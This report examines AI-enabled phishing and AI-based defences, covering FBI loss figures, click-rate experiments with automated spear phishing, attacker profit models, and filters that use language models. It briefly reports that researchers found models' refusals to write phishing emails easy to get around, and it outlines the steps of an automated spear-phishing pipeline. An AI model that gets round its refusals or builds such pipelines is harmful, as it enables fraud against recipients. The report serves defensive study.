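# AI-based defences against AI-enabled phishing and social engineering, and the comparison with antivirus and endpoint protection

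## Phishing, endpoint protection and the claim that links them

Phishing is an attempt to get money, passwords or other sensitive information by sending a message that appears to come from someone trustworthy. It is one form of social engineering, in which an attacker deceives someone into handing over money, access or information. Both are much older than today's AI. Language models, which are AI systems trained to produce and interpret text, have made it easy to write a convincing message to one particular person, and voice-cloning systems can imitate someone that person knows. Language models can also be used to check whether an incoming message is a trick. Security companies now sell AI-based defences, which rely mainly on a trained model rather than on fixed rules or lists of known attacks. Some of these companies compare their products with antivirus software and its successors.

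### Terms and examples

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary gives several definitions of *social engineering*. Some cover only tricking someone into revealing information, such as a password. Others also include unauthorised access and fraud, so they cover an accountant who is tricked into paying a forged invoice without revealing any information.

NIST's definition of *phishing* centres on a fake email or website used to obtain sensitive data. Microsoft (2026) published a typical example in September 2026, an email disguised as a message from ChatGPT that urged readers to click a malicious link. Attackers can send such an email unchanged to thousands of people.

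Spear phishing is phishing written for a particular recipient, using facts about them. Someone who posts photographs from a conference might receive an email from its supposed organiser, with a link to "your session recording". In practice, spear-phishing emails have often contained little personalisation. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) used AI judges to score real spear-phishing emails from the Anti-Phishing Working Group's collection and reports a score of only 8.6% for personalisation. The group is an industry body.

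In business email compromise, the attacker poses as a boss, colleague or supplier to redirect money or data, often using an email with no link or attachment. An FBI explainer, *Business Email Compromise*, gives the example of a message, apparently from a chief executive, asking her assistant to buy dozens of gift cards as staff rewards and email the serial numbers straight away. Some attackers write from a real account they have broken into, so the sender's address is genuine.

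Voice phishing is social engineering by phone or internet call, with or without a cloned voice. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes one variant, the "distress" scam, in which the caller imitates a relative in an emergency and asks for money. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to these scams in 2025.

Endpoint protection is security software that runs on a computer or phone and blocks or removes malicious programs. Antivirus is its oldest form. NIST's *Endpoint Protection Platform* entry also lists personal firewalls and tools that detect intrusions on the machine. For example, when an employee opens an attachment labelled as an invoice, antivirus software can recognise it as a known malicious program and block it.

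### The steps of an attack and where a defence can step in

A social-engineering attack usually has five steps. The attacker chooses a target, makes contact, wins the target's trust, gets the target to act, and turns that action into money. Defences can intervene at each step, though the tools used at different steps have little in common.

To choose a target, an attacker collects names and addresses and, for a personal attack, facts such as who approves payments and which suppliers a firm uses. Much of this is public, so an obvious defence is to expose less of it. *Digital Deception* (2023), a study of generative AI in phishing, lists legal limits on the personal data available for targeting as a countermeasure. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* divides the attacker's work into five phases: collecting targets, collecting information about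 them, writing the emails, sending them, and checking and improving them. Language models can automate each phase. The list does not include payment, for which a fraudster still needs a bank account or some other way to receive the money.

A filter can inspect an email before it reaches the inbox, and a phone network can block a call, but each defence works only on the channel it covers. The FBI notes that cryptocurrency investment scammers typically start with a text message, social media post, advertisement or dating app, then quickly move the conversation to a messaging platform. The filter that screened the first message may not cover that platform.

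An attacker may need one email or several months to win a victim's trust. *Detection and Amelioration of Social Engineering Vulnerability in Contingency Table Data* (2023), a statistics paper, suggests giving potential victims an automated assistant that monitors the exchange for signs of social engineering. An AI system that interprets language can help most at this stage, because the evidence is in what the attacker says and asks for. Using one here is also most intrusive, because it has to read or listen to private conversations.

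The target then enters a password on a fake site, opens a file, reads out a code or sends a payment. Endpoint protection works at this step but covers only some of these actions. It can stop a malicious program that the target starts, but it has nothing to remove when an accountant makes an ordinary bank transfer to the wrong account. Other safeguards do not require anyone to spot the lie, such as a rule that staff ring a supplier on a known number before changing its bank details. One-time login codes are weaker than they appear, because attackers can trick victims into passing them on.

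Social engineering can also target software that acts for a person. Visa and Mastercard both have programmes that aim to let AI agents pay on a user's behalf, and *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) points out that an attacker can then manipulate the agent instead of the user.

Banks can sometimes freeze stolen money after the victim has sent it, because transfers take time. In 2025 the FBI's recovery team asked banks to freeze funds in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion of attempted theft, and $679 million, or 58%, was frozen. In March 2025 a homebuyer in Missouri received an email, apparently from the title company handling the purchase, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to a fraudulent account. The FBI and its banking partners froze the account. In April a city government in Oregon fell for a business email compromise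 and sent over $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank contacted the sending bank, which recalled the money. This method can work even when nobody recognises the deceptive email, but it requires a complaint and fast action, and it reached only a small share of all cases in 2025.

### Reported losses and the share linked to AI

Total losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) came to $20.877 billion in 2025, up 26% from the year before. The centre received 1,008,597 complaints. Investment fraud accounted for $8.6 billion of the losses and business email compromise for $3.05 billion.

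The FBI's category for phishing and spoofing received more complaints than any other, 191,561, but accounted for only $216 million in losses. These figures understate the effect of phishing because each complaint has just one crime type, so a phishing email that led to a larger fraud may be counted only under that fraud.

The 2025 edition, published on 6 April 2026, was the first in the centre's 25-year history with a section on AI, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* noted. The FBI counted 22,364 complaints with an AI link and $893 million in losses. Dividing $893 million by $20,877 million gives 4.3%. The share varies widely between kinds of fraud:

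| Crime type, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses with an AI link | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All complaints | $20.88 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Tech and customer support fraud | $2.13 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
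| Phishing and spoofing | $216 million | $10 million | 4.8% |

These shares are probably too low. A complaint gets the AI label if the information in it refers to AI, but victims can report only what they noticed, and they often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a fluent email. Many do not notice the fraud itself. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people caught up in cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% of them were unaware of it. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), a trade-press analysis, therefore treats the $893 million as a minimum.

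That reading is probably right about the direction of the error, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The FBI takes the gap between $632 million in AI-linked investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses as showing that many victims miss the role of AI. The gap would look the same if most of those frauds had used no AI. A bogus fund that advertised "AI trading" could also be labelled AI-linked even if the fraudsters used no AI. The 4% figure is best read as the share of losses for which the complaint mentioned AI, and the share of frauds that used AI is unknown.

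Business email compromise is a second reason for caution. Language models are well suited to this kind of fraud, yet reported losses stayed roughly flat, at $2.95 billion in 2023, $2.77 billion in 2024 and $3.05 billion in 2025. Better defences may have offset better attacks, or attackers may already have had little trouble writing such emails, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

All these figures leave out victims who never file a complaint. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America estimated the true cost of online scams and crimes to Americans in 2025 at $148.2 billion, more than seven times the FBI's total. The federation's figure for AI-enabled fraud, $6.3 billion, is also about seven times the FBI's. The adjustment accounts for unreported fraud, but because it raises both figures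 by about the same factor, the AI share barely changes, and the adjustment does not correct for cases where victims failed to notice that AI was used.

### The claim and the main objection

The strongest argument for AI-based defence by analogy with antivirus starts with the history of computer viruses, which were once a mass problem that required every user to know which attachments not to open. Warnings helped only to a limited extent. The problem became manageable when software on every machine checked files automatically, received updates on new threats from a central source, and required almost no effort from the user. On this argument, deception is now where viruses were then. People judge each email and call alone, often in a hurry and with little information. A language model can check the thousandth message as carefully as the first and compare a request with the sender's earlier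 ones. If such a model screened every incoming message and call for everyone, phishing could become like viruses today, still present and sometimes costly, but no longer something most people have to guard against by themselves.

Much of the support for this comes from companies with a commercial interest in it. In a sponsored VentureBeat article, the email-security firm Abnormal Security extended the comparison to people, calling humans "the most vulnerable and the most valuable endpoints". The Cloud Security Alliance's *Our Shield Against Bad AI Is Good AI* presents the endpoint-protection company CrowdStrike as a model because its software worked in the background without burdening the user's device.

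Another vendor, Material Security, draws a different lesson from the same history. In *Email Security Is Stuck in Antivirus* (The Hacker News, 2025), it likens filters that act only before delivery to old-style antivirus, and argues that email needs its own version of endpoint detection and response. This later kind of endpoint protection records what programs do, flags suspicious behaviour and lets defenders isolate or repair the machine. The email version would record sign-ins, forwarding rules and shared files so that defenders can contain an attack that got through. That is a more modest goal than stopping the deception, and may be easier to achieve.

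The FBI's figures give the analogy some support. Reported losses from malware and ransomware (malicious programs that block access to a system until the victim pays) were about $52 million in 2025, roughly a sixtieth of the losses from business email compromise. But the ransomware figure normally leaves out lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims report no loss at all. The contrast may also reflect displacement, in which attackers move to another method when one is blocked. Palo Alto Networks' *From ILOVEYOU to AI Defenders*, a security vendor's history of email attacks, says that attackers turned from malicious attachments towards social engineering and financial fraud around 2015 because one well-made email to the right person paid better than a million bad ones. If that is what happened, part of the success against viruses was a shift to the kind of attack that AI-based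 defences are now meant to stop.

A single accuracy figure is not enough to judge whether a filter could do for deception what antivirus did for viruses. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the filter catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate messages or files that it wrongly flags. Each rate needs the other for context, since a filter that blocked everything would have a perfect detection rate but be useless. Interpreting them also requires the base rate, which is the share of all messages or files that are attacks. When attacks are rare, even a small false-alarm rate can produce false alarms that outnumber the real attacks caught.

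The main objection to the claim is that attackers have the same models and can use them to write the deception and test it against the defence. Phishing also targets a person rather than a machine, so no software update can stop the target from being persuaded.

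## What AI adds to a phishing attack

Tailoring an email to one person used to take a skilled fraudster a lot of time, so most attackers sent the same message to everyone. Language models remove most of that time. Two academic experiments have measured the effect on click rates, with headline results of 10% and 54%.

### From an email address to a tailored message

Automated spear phishing has three steps. A program first searches the web for the target's email address and downloads the pages it finds, such as a staff directory or a conference programme. A language model then uses these pages to write a short profile of the target's job, employer and interests. Finally, a model chooses a plausible sender and writes an email on a subject the target is likely to care about. A botanist might get an invitation to a workshop on plant genetics, and a payroll officer might get a notice about a training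 course.

Automated profiling makes mistakes. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues rated 88% of their tool's profiles as correct and sufficient. Another 8% described the right person but contained little of use, and 4% described someone else. An attacker can tolerate that error rate when each email costs only a few cents.

AI companies train their models to refuse requests for phishing emails, but the same researchers found these refusals easy to get around. A good phishing email can differ from a legitimate invitation only in the sender's intentions. An attacker can also run a freely available model on their own hardware, where no AI company can monitor or block them.

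### An experiment with 7,741 university employees

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested the automated process on employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. They started with 7,741 email addresses and found public information linked to 4,010 of them. The other 3,731 employees received only generic emails.

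One generic email was a fake password reset adapted from earlier training, and the other was a survey invitation that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote. The automated process personalised emails using the first five search results for each address and open models small enough to run on a single graphics card. A senior researcher also personalised emails by hand for 100 randomly selected people, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each.

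| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised automatically | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The published rate for the automated emails is 10.0%, because the researchers divided the clicks by the 3,310 emails they sent. Dividing by delivered emails, as they did for the other groups, gives 10.4%.

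The two generic emails did about equally well, which suggests that a model's writing gave little advantage when everyone received the same text. The gain came from personalisation. A person spending seven minutes on each email still personalised them more than twice as well as the small models, but needed almost 12 hours for 100 emails. The automated process produced 4,010 emails in about 50 hours for roughly $120, or three cents each. Most of that was the estimated cost of renting the graphics card.

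Czybik and colleagues also report that personalisation multiplied the click rate by 2.74. That figure compares all personalised emails, including those written by hand (10.8%), with all generic ones (3.9%). The automated personalised emails alone had a click rate of 10.0%, about 2.6 times the generic average.

Even 2.6 probably overstates the effect of personalisation, because the groups contained different people. Most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who clicked less often than their colleagues. A fairer comparison covers only employees with public information:

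| Public information about the recipient | Automated personalised emails | Generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| Least | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
| Most | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| All three groups | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 5.9% (32 of 547) |

On this basis, personalisation multiplied the click rate by about 1.8. The uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval about 1.25 to 2.5) because the generic emails in this comparison drew only 32 clicks.

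Personalisation barely helped with the employees who had the most public information. Czybik and colleagues suggest that models given more material used fewer concrete details and wrote less convincing emails. The evidence for this is mixed. Longer source texts did lead to looser profiles, but the median email reused 17% of the profile's words in this group and 18% in the other two. Another explanation may be that academics with more public information are more used to unsolicited conference invitations.

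The click rates were probably lower because the university trains its employees regularly and had warned them at least a week earlier that a phishing exercise was coming. The university also exempted the sending server from its spam filter, which favoured the attacker. This may have made little difference, since the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers exposed it to the attacks. The experiment measured only clicks, so it does not show how many people would have gone on to enter a password or lose money.

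### Where the 54% comes from

In a study published in February 2026, Heiding and colleagues obtained much higher click rates from 101 volunteers, recruited around universities through flyers and mailing lists with the offer of a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field when they signed up, and agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not tell them that the emails would be simulated phishing.

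The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups. In the group that received a generic email adapted from real spam, 12% clicked. The click rate was 54% for both an email written by human experts and fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that a person had checked and sometimes corrected.

With about 25 people in each group, these rates are rough. The 12% represents three people, and a 95% confidence interval for the fully automated emails runs from about 35% to 71%. The tie between the model and the experts is also less impressive than it sounds, because the experts wrote a single email for their whole group, an invitation to join a research project, while the model wrote to each volunteer individually. In Braunschweig, where a person also tailored each email, the person clearly beat the models.

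The 54% and 10% results can both be right because the two experiments tested different situations. The volunteers had signed up for emails and supplied facts that helped the tool find them online. The Braunschweig employees had not signed up, and their employer had just warned them about phishing. Generic emails also reflected this difference, succeeding about three times as often with the volunteers (12% against 3.9%). Heiding and colleagues also had a stronger tool, which used commercial models and kept searching until it had enough information. The 10% result is the better guide for an ordinary workplace, although it comes from a single university.

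Neither experiment shows what current models can do. Heiding and colleagues mainly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, and the Braunschweig test used small open models from 2024 and early 2025. Models available in late 2026 are far more capable. Czybik and colleagues treat the 24.2% for hand-written emails as an upper bound on what better models could achieve, but the person writing those emails had only seven minutes per target, and a better model could well outperform that.

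*AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025), by Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, reports that AI has overtaken people at phishing. Hoxhunt's AI agent fooled 2.78% of recipients in March 2025, against 2.25% for its human team. The AI had trailed by 31% in 2023, and Hoxhunt describes the change as a 55% improvement. But the AI's own rate fell slightly over that period, from 2.9% to 2.78%, while the human team's fell much further, from 4.2% to 2.25%. Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Hoxhunt’s research on AI-powered phishing versus human-written phishing* (2025) notes that all the recipients had trained on Hoxhunt's platform, and suggests that the human team's rate fell because recipients had become better at spotting human-written attacks.

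Hoxhunt warns against comparing the absolute rates from 2023 with later ones, because it had moved from single prompts to an agent. The comparison between November 2024 and March 2025 is more useful. The rate for the agent, which Hoxhunt sells, rose from 2.1% to 2.78%, while the human team's barely changed. Part of the agent's task was to improve attacks that people had written, so the test did not purely compare people with AI.

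Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* (2025) also gives a click rate of 54% for AI-automated phishing emails, compared with 12% for standard attempts, but omits the details of the experiment. Microsoft did not measure these rates in its own email traffic. Both match the preprint of the volunteer study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), which the report cites two sentences later for a claim about profits.

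Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) presents the 54% as a rate that "we are seeing" when attackers build AI into their phishing operations, although the figure comes from about 25 volunteers rather than real attacks. The article's only reference is the 2025 report. It also describes the change from 12% to 54% as a 450% increase, when the correct figure is 350%.

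### What a campaign would earn

Heiding and colleagues also estimated how AI changes the profits of phishing. Their model works like this:

Profit per email = (click rate × conversion rate × payout) − (hourly wage × hours per email) − running costs

The click rates come from the researchers' experiment. The conversion rate is the share of clicks that lead to a payout. No reliable figure exists for phishing, so they used low, medium and high rates from ordinary online marketing (0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9%). They took an average payout of $136 from industry estimates. The wage represents what the attacker could earn in another job.

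The following example uses the medium conversion rate and a global average wage of $2.25 an hour:

| | Fully automated | Expert by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Click rate | 53.8% | 54.2% |
| Expected revenue per email | $1.72 | $1.73 |
| Running costs per email | $0.05 | $0.01 |
| Cost of the attacker's time | $0.04 (1 minute) | $1.13 (30 minutes) |
| Profit per email | $1.63 | $0.60 |
| Emails per hour | 60 | 2 |
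| Profit per hour | $98 | $1.20 |

Manual and automated phishing bring in almost the same revenue per email. Automation earns more per hour because an hour of the attacker's time is enough for 60 emails instead of two. Phishing by hand would earn less than the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, while automated phishing would earn $66 an hour more than that wage.

Heiding and colleagues state that AI can make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable, but they do not show how they arrived at this figure, which Microsoft repeated. In the example above, hourly profit rises about 80-fold, or about 36-fold with the high conversion rate. Profit per email rises only 2.7-fold in the example. A gain of around 50 times therefore assumes that the attacker can fill every hour saved with new targets, and that they click as readily as the volunteers did.

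The estimate also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which the researchers acknowledge probably makes it too high. If each payout required another five hours of work, hourly profit in the example would fall from $98 to about $19 for automated phishing, but only from $1.20 to about $0.80 for the expert, because so few of the expert's emails lead to a payout. Once writing takes almost no time, the remaining work largely determines how much an attacker can earn.

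Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the tool also costs $16,120, for 260 hours of a programmer's time. In the example, an attacker would have to email 9,878 people to recover that sum, or about 69,000 if the click rate were 10%, as in Braunschweig.

The same researchers estimate that a language model can screen 1,000 emails for $3 to $9 at 2025 prices. That is less than a cent per email, but the defender has to screen every email, while the attacker pays only for the attacks. If 1% of emails are phishing, a rough industry estimate, screening costs 34 to 89 cents per attack. Sending one automated email costs the attacker about nine cents, including time. In the example, the expected loss per attack is $1.72, so screening would still be worthwhile. With a 10% click rate, the expected loss drops to 32 cents, and screening every email would not quite pay for itself. A company that could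 lose millions to a single fraudulent transfer has much more reason to pay for screening.

### The costs that remain

Sceptics argue that the difficulty of writing messages never limited phishing. An attacker also needs web domains and servers, a way past the filters, a working fake login page, and somewhere to send the money. Language models help much less with these than with writing.

Tycoon2FA, a subscription service for phishing, shows how much of the phishing business is infrastructure. Microsoft says the service generated tens of millions of phishing emails a month and, at its peak, accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts Microsoft blocked. It intercepted passwords and login sessions in real time, so attackers could get past multifactor authentication, the extra login check that often uses a one-time code. Separate services handled the email templates, the infrastructure,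 the sending and the sale of access.

In 2026 Microsoft, working with Europol and industry partners, seized 330 of the service's domains. Microsoft says the disruption contributed to sustained declines in several major phishing techniques in the second quarter, while attackers expanded into Microsoft Teams. Language models were as easy to obtain as before, so the declines support the sceptics' view that infrastructure matters more than the models.

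Research on criminal forums gives the sceptics some further support. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) divides the activity of a fraud community on Dread, a dark-web forum, into six stages. Only 8 of more than 1,000 AI-related events were in the execution and extraction stages. Most discussion of AI was in the capability stage, where posts about it attracted about as much engagement as other posts. This is evidence of what fraudsters talk about, which may differ from what they do. They also have good reasons not to discuss on a forum how they collect their money.

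*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of the cybercrime underground up to the end of 2025, reports some early use of AI in large-scale, low-profit schemes and in the logistics of cybercrime, but no widespread disruption. Low-skilled criminals got little benefit from AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. That finding is about programming, so it is only indirect evidence about writing phishing emails.

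The sceptics are probably right about bulk phishing. An attacker who sends one template to a million people writes it only once, and in Braunschweig the model's generic email did no better than the human one. Their argument is weaker for spear phishing, where the attacker has to research and write each message. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes per target to match by hand what their tool produced. An attacker who already has working infrastructure can now send a tailored email to everyone in an organisation, including people on whom a fraudster would never have spent half an hour.

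### How much real phishing uses AI

Most estimates of the share of phishing emails written with AI come from security vendors, and they vary widely. Hoxhunt estimated that AI wrote between 0.7% and 4.7% of the phishing emails that got past filters in 2024. In Hoxhunt's *Phishing Trends Report*, the AI-generated share of reported threats stays between 1% and 4% before rising to 56% in December 2025 and falling to 40% in January 2026. Kaseya, another vendor, concluded that AI-generated phishing became the norm during 2025, according to ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Hoxhunt's low figures for most of that year, unless the two companies were counting different things.

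Hoxhunt relies on indirect signs of AI use, which SC Media lists as descriptive comments in an email's underlying code, emojis that emphasise an action, and overly polished or formal language. A careful attacker can remove all of these, and some people write formally without AI, so the count could be too low or too high. The jump from under 5% to 56% could also come from a few very large campaigns that shared a template, while most attackers worked as before.

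The most common theme in these emails, at 18.6%, was a free offer, such as a car emergency kit or airline rewards. Another 13.1% impersonated banks, insurers or payment companies, while fake invoices and messages from human resources each made up about 8%. Attackers can send most of these emails without knowing anything about the recipient, which suggests that they have so far used AI mainly for bulk phishing, and much less for the individually researched emails that did well in the experiments.

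However, the number of emails is a poor guide to the damage. Czybik and colleagues cite a 2023 report in which the security vendor Barracuda Networks found that spear phishing made up only 0.1% of phishing emails but was linked to 66% of data breaches. A small number of AI-written spear-phishing emails could therefore do considerable harm while barely changing Hoxhunt's percentages.

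## How AI-based filters recognise phishing

Email filters run several checks on each message and combine the results. Some checks, such as looking up a link in a list of known phishing sites, need no AI. Others depend on trained models, and the newest use a language model to judge what the sender is trying to achieve. Products differ in the order of the checks and the weight they give to each, and vendors publish few details.

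### One email through the filter

A phishing email from May 2026 shows what each check can contribute. *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026) describes it as one of the notable samples in a test by the security publication Virus Bulletin. The email had the subject "Emailing: Customer PO" and asked the recipient to process a purchase order. The attached Word document contained a link for viewing the order. The link led to a phishing page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and anyone can host a web page.

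The receiving server first checks whether a message really comes from the domain in the sender's address. This message passed the check because it came from a genuine Microsoft 365 business account that an attacker had probably taken over.

Next, the filter looks up the reputation of the sending server, the sender's domain and any links. A newly registered domain or a link seen in earlier attacks counts against the message. The purchase-order email came from Microsoft's servers and linked to GitHub, both of which normally have good reputations. Another attacker in the same test sent a fake domain-suspension notice through Jira, a ticketing service, so the email carried a valid signature from Jira's owner, Atlassian.

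A text classifier then estimates from the wording how likely the message is to be phishing. It has to be fast because it reads every message. In *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails*, Eskandarian, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) trained a larger model on real and AI-written phishing, then trained a much smaller one to reproduce its judgements. The small model scored within 1 to 2.5 points of far bigger ones on a 100-point accuracy measure and ran 80% to 95% faster. The purchase-order email gave a classifier little evidence, since its text was short, plain and businesslike. Microsoft's filter had marked it as not spam.

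A more thorough filter also opens the attachment, follows the link in an isolated browser and inspects the page. This is probably the most useful check for this email, because the attacker had moved everything openly deceptive out of the message. The filter can also check whether the email fits the sender's past behaviour, for example whether this company has ever sent the recipient a purchase order. Finally, a language model can analyse the message together with the results of the earlier checks, and might flag that a company has no obvious reason to keep its purchase orders on an unrelated GitHub page.

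The filter combines these signals into a score. It delivers low-scoring messages, adds a warning to doubtful ones and holds high-scoring ones in quarantine, where an administrator can release them. A stricter threshold catches more phishing but delays more genuine messages, such as purchase orders. Some products keep checking after delivery and remove a message from the inbox if new evidence arrives, for example when another customer reports the same link.

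### Comparing a message with past correspondence

When a business email compromise message contains no link for the filter to inspect, the best clue may be that it asks for something the apparent sender has never requested before. A behavioural filter builds a profile of normal correspondence for each employee and each outside contact. A supplier's profile can include the addresses it uses, the people it writes to, its usual hours, its writing style and the bank account on its invoices. The filter scores each new message by how far it departs from the profile.

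Some departures matter much more than others. A simple way to weigh them is:

Weight of a feature = share of fraudulent messages with it ÷ share of legitimate messages with it

Suppose, as an invented example, that 0.5% of genuine invoices from established suppliers announce new bank details, compared with 80% of fraudulent ones. New bank details then multiply the odds of fraud by 160. If 10% of genuine invoices and 30% of fraudulent ones arrive at an unusual hour, the hour multiplies the odds by only 3. Together, the two features multiply the odds by 480, provided they are independent. A separate profile for each supplier helps because these multipliers depend on what is normal for that supplier. An email sent at 3 a.m. is weak evidence of fraud if the supplier often writes at night, but much stronger if it has only ever written during office hours.

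Comparing an email with the sender's earlier correspondence can catch an attacker who has taken over a real account, because the attacker passes the sender checks but still has to ask for something unusual. This method is much weaker against strangers. In The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026), the email-security company Proofpoint describes an attacker who contacted more than 30 estate agents at one company. Each email came from a different account and asked about a different property in different words. Every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting. In one conversation, the invitation arrived 13 minutes after the first enquiry and contained a genuine Google link that redirected to an unrelated site. The filter had no earlier correspondence from any of these senders, and estate agents cannot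 treat every new enquiry as suspicious.

Proofpoint concludes that behaviour is becoming a weaker signal, because AI can imitate a sender's style and write replies that fit the conversation. It recommends judging messages by what the sender wants the recipient to do, which is also the method it sells. The example supports that conclusion for first contacts, but the case is less clear for established suppliers. Although AI can remove odd wording and bad timing, a fraudster who wants to redirect a payment still has to supply a new account number.

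### Checking which brand a page imitates

A fake login page has to resemble the real one, and reference-based page detection takes advantage of this. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a detector that identifies the brand a page appears to belong to, then checks whether the page's web address belongs to that brand. A page that looks like PayPal's but sits at payp0l.com fails the check. Copying the original more closely makes the brand easier to recognise, so it does not help the attacker.

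Earlier detectors such as Phishpedia and PhishIntention compare a page with a fixed list of brands and their web addresses, relying heavily on logos. Such lists take a lot of work to maintain and leave out many smaller brands. *KnowPhish* (2024) automatically collected information on about 20,000 brands and used a language model to find the brand in a page's text, so its detector also works on pages without a logo.

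Liu, Lin and colleagues, in *Less Defined Knowledge and More True Alarms*, removed the list altogether. Their detector, PhishLLM, relies on the fact that a language model has already absorbed the web addresses of a huge number of companies during training. It works like this:

1. The language model names the brand that the page presents and the address that belongs to it.
2. A search engine checks the answer, because language models sometimes invent addresses.
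3. The language model judges whether the page is trying to collect a password or other credentials.
4. The detector raises an alarm if the page asks for credentials and its address does not match the brand.

PhishLLM's detection rate was 21% to 66% higher than that of earlier detectors, with almost no loss of precision (the share of alarms that are correct). In field studies, it found six times as many previously unknown phishing pages as PhishIntention.

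The gap between language models and the older detectors was even bigger in a larger test. For *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, Ji and Kim (2025) collected 19,131 real phishing pages and 243 legitimate ones. They gave each language model every page's address, screenshot and code, and asked for a verdict, which could be "uncertain".

| Detector | Phishing pages flagged | Legitimate pages flagged | Legitimate pages marked uncertain |
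|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 2.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Phishpedia, extended list | 43.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| PhishIntention, extended list | 31.8% | 0.4% | 0% |

The older detectors' original brand lists covered 53 of the 253 brands in the phishing set. Ji and Kim added 190 more brands, but this raised Phishpedia's detection rate only from 35.2% to 43.2%, and PhishIntention's from 27.9% to 31.8%. Missing brands therefore explain only a small part of the failures. The choice of pages may explain some of the rest, because they kept at most three pages from each group of similar designs, which made unusual designs more common in the test than in real traffic.

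The language models detected more of the phishing pages but also wrongly flagged more of the legitimate ones. GPT-4.1 correctly classified only 75% of the legitimate pages. Ji and Kim attribute the false alarms mainly to requests for personal data, which genuine login pages also make.

Newer systems let the model choose which evidence to collect. *MemoPhishAgent* (Chen, Kafai and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that can read a page's text, examine its screenshot or individual images, search the web and follow further links. After each check, it chooses the next one. It also stores past investigations, and if a new page closely resembles enough earlier ones, it adopts their majority verdict without investigating the new page.

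On a standard set of 5,000 phishing and 5,000 legitimate web addresses, MemoPhishAgent detected 98.6% of the phishing, compared with 72.0% for PhishLLM. But the published accuracy figures imply that it also flagged about 12.5% of the legitimate addresses, roughly twice PhishLLM's 6%. The gap in false alarms was larger on a second benchmark, where MemoPhishAgent's rate was about 28% and PhishLLM's was 6%. Chen and colleagues deliberately accepted more false alarms because another security service verifies what their system flags. That makes sense for links already under suspicion, but the same settings would be a poor choice for checking every link in an ordinary inbox.

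Several of the researchers work at Amazon, which uses the system on about 60,000 high-risk links a week. The paper's abstract gives that figure alongside a detection rate of 91.4%, which comes from a separate collection of 2,765 links from social media and forums, 516 of them phishing. The rate is therefore little evidence of how well the system performs on the links Amazon checks each week.

Reference-based detection also cannot work when a page imitates no known brand, or when an email simply asks for a bank transfer, because there is nothing to compare.

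### Asking a language model for a judgement

A language model can judge such a request directly. It receives the sender's address, the subject and the text, along with instructions on what to look for and how to answer. Under one instruction in *PhishDebate* (2025), written for web pages, the model must look for emotional manipulation, urgency, impersonation and requests for sensitive information. It must return a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, and the words or phrases that support the verdict. A person can then check the reasons, which a simple text classifier does not provide.

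Heiding and colleagues tested how well language models detect phishing in 2024, alongside their experiment on volunteers. They first gave five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1) 20 emails, of which 15 were phishing or spam and five were legitimate. They asked the models to identify the intent behind each email, then asked separately how suspicious it was.

The models did better when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked about its purpose, probably because a good phishing email has a believable purpose. A model can correctly describe a fake invitation to a research project as an invitation without considering whether it is genuine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified all 20 emails correctly when asked whether they were suspicious. Heiding and colleagues say in their introduction that asking about suspicion did not increase false alarms, but they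 report extensive false alarms from Mistral's model in their results.

The researchers then gave 381 emails to the two most promising models and counted an email as flagged if the model rated it more than 50% likely to be suspicious:

| Type of email | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 18 | 0% | 11% |
| AI-written, for the volunteers | 51 | 100% | 15% |
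| AI-written, for invented people | 250 | 100% | 18% |
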